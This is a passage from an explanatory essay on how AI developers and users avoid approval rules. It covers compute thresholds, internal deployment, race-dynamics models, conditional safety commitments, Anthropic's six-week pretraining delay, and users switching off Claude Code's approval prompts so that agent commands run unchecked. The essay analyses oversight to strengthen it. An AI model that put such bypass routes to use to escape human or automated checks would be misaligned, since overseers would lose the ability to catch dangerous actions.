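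The incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on how abruptly the duties begin. If crossing the threshold costs $20 million in tests and delay, and the extra computing would make a model worth only $12 million more, the developer stays below it. If the duties came in four steps of $5 million, spread over a wider range of computing, avoiding any one step would save only a quarter as much.

### Using the model at home, or releasing it elsewhere

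If the approval rule begins at public release, the simplest way to avoid it is to keep the model inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets frontier AI laws, applies to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", to address the risk that they evade oversight. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High in capability can remain in development without the safeguards it would need for release.

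A longer release review can widen this gap. Suppose Alder finishes a better model every two months and each one waits six months for approval. Alder's staff could be using a model three generations ahead of anything the public has. The review delays Alder's income from customers but not its research, so the company has more reason to use its best models to build the next ones.

Of Anthropic's two measures of November 2026, only one restricts internal use. The pause that Eadicicco reported applies only to general releases. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that improves later models. Amodei wants the law to go further. In passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he proposes a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, and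 he would give the government the power to block either.

Such a law would be harder to enforce than a rule about public release, which anyone can see happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes addressing this with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. They don't approve anything, but without someone like them, enforcing an approval rule for internal use would depend on the company's own account of that use.

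Companies can also release a product in some countries and not others. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models from the European Union, citing regulatory uncertainty. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones until April 2025, citing competition law. These cases are only indirect evidence, because neither dispute was about AI approval and Apple only delayed its release. But they suggest that companies will hold products back from a large, rich market when they dislike its rules or can't tell what the rules require.

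This is lawful, and the rule has worked in the sense that it keeps out a product that doesn't comply. But it protects the country less than it seems to against catastrophic risks. If Alder sells Heron everywhere except Europe, Europeans can't use it, but they can still catch a disease that someone made with its help.

Companies can also move training abroad. US export rules limit which chips Chinese companies may buy, so Chinese laboratories have rented computing capacity in other countries. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news digest, relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia's sales staff have told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of the capacity under new contracts to non-Chinese buyers. Five unnamed people described the instruction, which Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied. The instruction would not affect old contracts, and Chinese buyers could still get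 up to 49 percent of the new capacity.

### When users turn the questions off

Surveys suggest that many employees use AI tools their employers haven't approved. Salesforce's *More than Half of Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools at Work* (2023) surveyed about 14,000 workers in 14 countries. Of those who used generative AI at work, 55 percent had used unapproved tools and 40 percent had used banned ones. A tool can be unapproved without being banned, because the employer may never have considered it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues covering 47 countries, found that almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy.

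People may underreport conduct that could get them into trouble, and those who never learned their employer's policy can't say whether they broke it. The surveys also don't show how much harm resulted. But an employer that bans a useful tool without offering another should expect some staff to keep using it unchecked.

Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code's users have turned approval prompts off at some point or told the agent not to ask again about a command. That figure includes both people who got tired of approving one harmless command and people who let the agent do anything. The better measure is the share of interactive sessions that start with the prompts off, which is 25 percent.

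A less obvious way to avoid approval is to write rules that let some commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written such rules, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Some rules allow every command. Many others allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can do almost anything. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether about half of all users have such broad rules, or about half of those who wrote rules, which would be a quarter of all users.

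Human approval can miss most dangerous commands, and bypassing it means even fewer are caught. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands when asked for approval. If a quarter of sessions skip approval and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, the share caught falls to about 10 percent.

Turning off an approval prompt is usually lawful, because the product offers the setting. It may still breach an employer's policy, and the employer can prevent it by locking the setting company-wide.

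| Conduct | Breach or lawful avoidance | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Training slightly below a compute threshold | Lawful | A second trigger, such as test results |
| Understating the computing used | Breach | Checks on data centres |
| Using an unreleased model internally | Lawful if the rule starts at release | Approval before internal use |
| Withholding a product from one country | Lawful | Clearer rules, or similar rules elsewhere |
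| Renting restricted chips abroad | Often lawful | Rules on remote use as well as sales |
| Turning off an agent's prompts | Lawful, unless the employer forbids it | Locked settings and fewer needless prompts |
| Using an AI tool the employer has banned | Breach of company policy | An approved tool that does the job |

### Why a race makes caution expensive

A company has more reason to avoid approval when a competitor can use the waiting time to overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its caution.

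A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose Alder is ahead of a rival, Birch, by 0.3. Let *e* be 0.5, and suppose both companies know who is ahead and by how much. If Alder chose a caution of 0.8, Birch could win by choosing a caution slightly below 0.5. Winning that way is worth almost 0.5 to Birch, while letting Alder win is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so Birch overtakes. Birch gains by overtaking whenever Alder's caution is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, both choices are worth 0.3 to Birch.

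The leader can still win with a caution of at most its lead divided by *e*. Alder therefore wins with a caution of 0.6 and a 40 percent chance of disaster. If its lead were only 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 80 percent. If *e* then fell to 0.2 because each company trusted the other more, that chance would drop to 50 percent.

More competitors usually means smaller leads. If each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere in some range, the gap between the best two teams averages a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

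Better information about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. If *e* is 0.5 and two teams' abilities are spread evenly over a range of 0.5, the average risk is 50 percent when neither team knows either team's ability and 67 percent when both teams know both. A team that learns it is barely ahead gives up caution to stay ahead. This complicates the case for transparency laws, although those laws also reveal how careful companies are, which might reassure rivals.

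Now suppose an approver demands a minimum level of caution. With Alder ahead by 0.3 and *e* at 0.5, the model gives these results:

| Rule | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Alder | 40% |
| Only Alder must reach 0.7 | Birch | 60% |
| Only Alder must reach 0.95 | Birch | 35% |
| Both must reach 0.7 | Alder | 0% |

A moderate rule that applies only to Alder makes disaster more likely. If Alder has to reach a caution of 0.7, Birch can win with just under 0.4. A very strict rule for Alder alone makes disaster slightly less likely, because Birch can win while still being fairly careful. If the 0.7 rule applies to both companies, Birch can't go lower, and Alder can use its whole lead to be as careful as possible.

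The model assumes that caution can remove all the risk, that an approver can measure it, and that there is only one race with one winner, so the zero is not a forecast. But the model does show why a company might sincerely support a strict law for everybody and still refuse to follow the same rule alone.

It also leaves out any reward for being careful. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to look responsible. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also points out that a company racing to set the example speeds up the race to develop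 AI. Reputation probably spreads safeguards that are easy to adopt, but it has less influence when being careful means losing months.

### When regulating a race helps

A rule that binds everyone can still do harm if the danger is small. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models companies that either take safety precautions or skip them to move faster and risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Over time, companies copy whichever approach earns more.

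When the prize is close, the result depends on that risk and on *s*, the speed of a company that skips precautions compared with one that takes them. Companies skip precautions although all of them would do better by taking them if the risk lies between

1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, that range runs from 33 to 78 percent, and regulation helps within it. Above 78 percent, companies take precautions without being required to. Below 33 percent, skipping precautions produces more total benefit because the technology arrives sooner, so enforcing them does more harm than good. When the prize is further away, Han and colleagues found conditions in which a government should encourage risk-taking.

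The 33 percent limit looks high because this version counts only the companies' losses. If a disaster also does harm to outsiders equal to ten times the value of the prize, the lower limit becomes (1 − 1/*s*) divided by 1 + 10, so precautions are better for society once the risk exceeds about 3 percent. The companies would still skip precautions at any risk up to 78 percent, because their own incentives haven't changed. The case for regulating a race therefore depends mostly on harm to outsiders.

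### Promises that depend on rivals

Two leading developers account for competition in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version, said the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

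Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The last condition limits how far standards can fall, because OpenAI can't lower its own to the level of a careless rival's. But the third condition is weaker than it sounds. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second dangerous model may add little to the overall risk, so the condition is easiest to meet when standards are already slipping.

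Anthropic's change went further. According to GovAI, its earlier policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't keep risk acceptable, whatever other developers did. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, because the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones stopped. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

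The policy now contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, those that have crossed the research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
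| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic has not promised to pause in the case that is most dangerous according to the race model. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing, and an April 2026 revision made that clearer.

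A company can also easily escape the second promise, because one careless competitor is enough to release it. If each of five competitors independently has an 80 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Promises like these work best when companies can check on each other, which is another argument for embedded evaluators.

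People disagree over whether Anthropic broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the commitments broken, and that some now trust no company's safety promises. Even with the warning, a commitment to pause could do little to prevent a race if it lapsed whenever competitors sped up.

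### Anthropic's six-week delay

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to any incident. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

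He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Investors didn't seem to mind. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent that day. Other news may explain the rise, but it doesn't support the idea that share prices always fall when a company acts cautiously.

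Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can spend the six weeks finding better methods, which then make the delayed training run more productive.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, because it applies again each time a new model arrives. Two analyses estimate the effect of keeping such a wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

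| Measure | Lifland: delay until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland: delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Gould and Bostock: delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement between the two analyses does not independently confirm either one. Lifland calls the uncertainty high. In both analyses, the wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is nearly as good.

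The figure of two or three days measures only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed, whereas Anthropic's main aim was better security and alignment. If six weeks of work stopped a thief from copying the weights, the delay would be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause.

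A third commenter used a numerical example to explain why Anthropic doesn't stop altogether. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if your company builds the technology quickly, and a 60 percent chance if another company does. Stopping alone then lowers the chance by 20 points. The arithmetic is correct, but every company in the race could believe it is the safest. They can't all be right, and if they all keep building because of that belief, the winner may be a company that gives only a 60 percent chance of things going well.

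An agreement to slow down together would avoid this, but competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Whatever the court decides, the threat of a suit makes each company more cautious about discussing a delay with the others. When Anthropic did delay, it acted alone, though OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

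### Deadlines with a default

Limiting how long approval can take is one way to make avoiding it less attractive, because an open-ended review gives a company a reason to look for a way around it.

A deadline also needs a default for models that haven't been reviewed in time, though no default makes up for having too few reviewers. Suppose an office can review two models a month and companies submit three. If late models are approved automatically, one model a month goes through without a review. If they have to wait, the queue grows by one a month and reaches twelve after a year.

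A sensible compromise is that if the reviewer misses the deadline, hosted models are approved by default and the publication of weights is refused. The deadline would then put more pressure on the reviewer for hosted models, where mistakes are easier to correct.

A fixed waiting period avoids some of the problem, because nobody has to judge whether a model is safe before the period ends. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve later ones, and would let an agency extend it. Lifland also supports waiting periods, and would rather limit the computing used for AI research than block models until their safety catches up. He argues that disputes over safety judgments are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. A fixed wait or computing limit also gives lobbyists less to argue about, but it delays safe and dangerous models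 equally.

### Rules that bind every rival

A law that covers all the companies in a race removes most of the penalty for being careful. It also removes the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying a government rather than making a deal with each other. American companies could all wait 60 days without any losing its place to another.

Developers that must wait for approval could still lose ground to Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would set them back about four months in total, or between a third and two thirds of that lead. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain an extra year or two. If the delay keeps growing in line with Gould and Bostock's two estimates, gaining even one year would require a wait of about six months for each model and would use up the whole lead.

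Amodei accepts that coordination with China matters, but considers a domestic slowdown worthwhile by itself. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Lifland seems right that an American law can't provide years of slowdown, but it could still provide months, which may be enough to fix known problems such as weak security.

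### Approval at the chips

Approval could instead apply to the use of advanced chips, which few companies make and which developers need in very large numbers to train a frontier model. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. If using that many chips together required permission, a developer could not easily avoid the rule by renaming a model or dividing itself into subsidiaries.

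Such a rule has to cover remote use as well as sales, because renting chips abroad has already shown how it can be evaded. Mowshowitz lists Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as chip bills that Amodei supports. The reported 51 percent rule shows another danger. If it exists, a private company is deciding who may train large models, and it does so through spoken instructions that nobody can appeal.

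Better training methods weaken chip controls, as they do any compute threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, the same capability would need only about 3,600 chips after two years, which many more organisations could gather unnoticed. Controlling chips is therefore most useful for the largest training runs in the next few years, and it does nothing about models whose weights are already public.

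### A lighter route for low-risk cases

People avoid approval less when harmless actions go through quickly. The payroll company Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. The automated check has since blocked something in about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions. Auto mode also ignores any user-written rule broad enough to let the agent run any code, which closes a less obvious way to avoid approval without adding prompts.

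This is the most promising remedy for single actions because it removes the reason for avoiding the rule. A check that catches 89 percent of dangerous commands and stays on protects users better than a stricter one they switch off. Even if users turned it off in a quarter of sessions, it would catch about 67 percent overall.

For releases, the lighter route might be a short review for small updates to a hosted model, but developers would then have a reason to describe every change as small. If Alder improved Heron by 20 percent five times, each update might qualify, even though the last version would be about two and a half times as capable as the first. Amodei's waiting period has the same weakness, because it applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version rather than the version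 just before it.
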